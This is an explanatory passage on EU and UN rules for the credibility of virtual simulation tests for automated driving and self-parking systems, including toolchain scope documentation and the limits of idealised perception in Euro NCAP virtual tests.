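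The amending *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the credibility rules unchanged but added requirements for cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and tests place an object of this size behind curves and on ramps. Because the specified size is a detection limit, a simulated test of it would need correct absolute brightness. In an underground car park, simulating too few light bounces can make the brightness wrong.

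The United Nations regulation of June 2026, which includes credibility criteria for virtual tests, is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and countries have six months to block it (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

The UN forum behind it also prepared a parallel global technical regulation. The proposal requires virtual, track and road tests, together with a documented argument that the system is safe, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A late change, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The text put to the vote in June 2026 included this change, according to a session report on the same site. For a rendered night test, the scope might be dry asphalt, low-beam headlamps and pedestrians between 20 and 60 metres away, with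 wet roads and oncoming high beams listed as untested.

Similar rules apply to systems that steer and brake while a human driver remains responsible. The UN regulation on these systems, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

An approved toolchain is not necessarily suitable for testing perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests. The simulated car may then receive the correct position of every pedestrian without having to find anyone in an image. A good result is evidence about the car's planning and braking, but not about its cameras.

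Lambertenghi and colleagues report that UN guidelines on testing automated driving recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any claim that the virtual tests are valid beyond the scenarios compared. Regulators have not agreed on how far to rely on virtual tests. At a workshop on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, the open questions included levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
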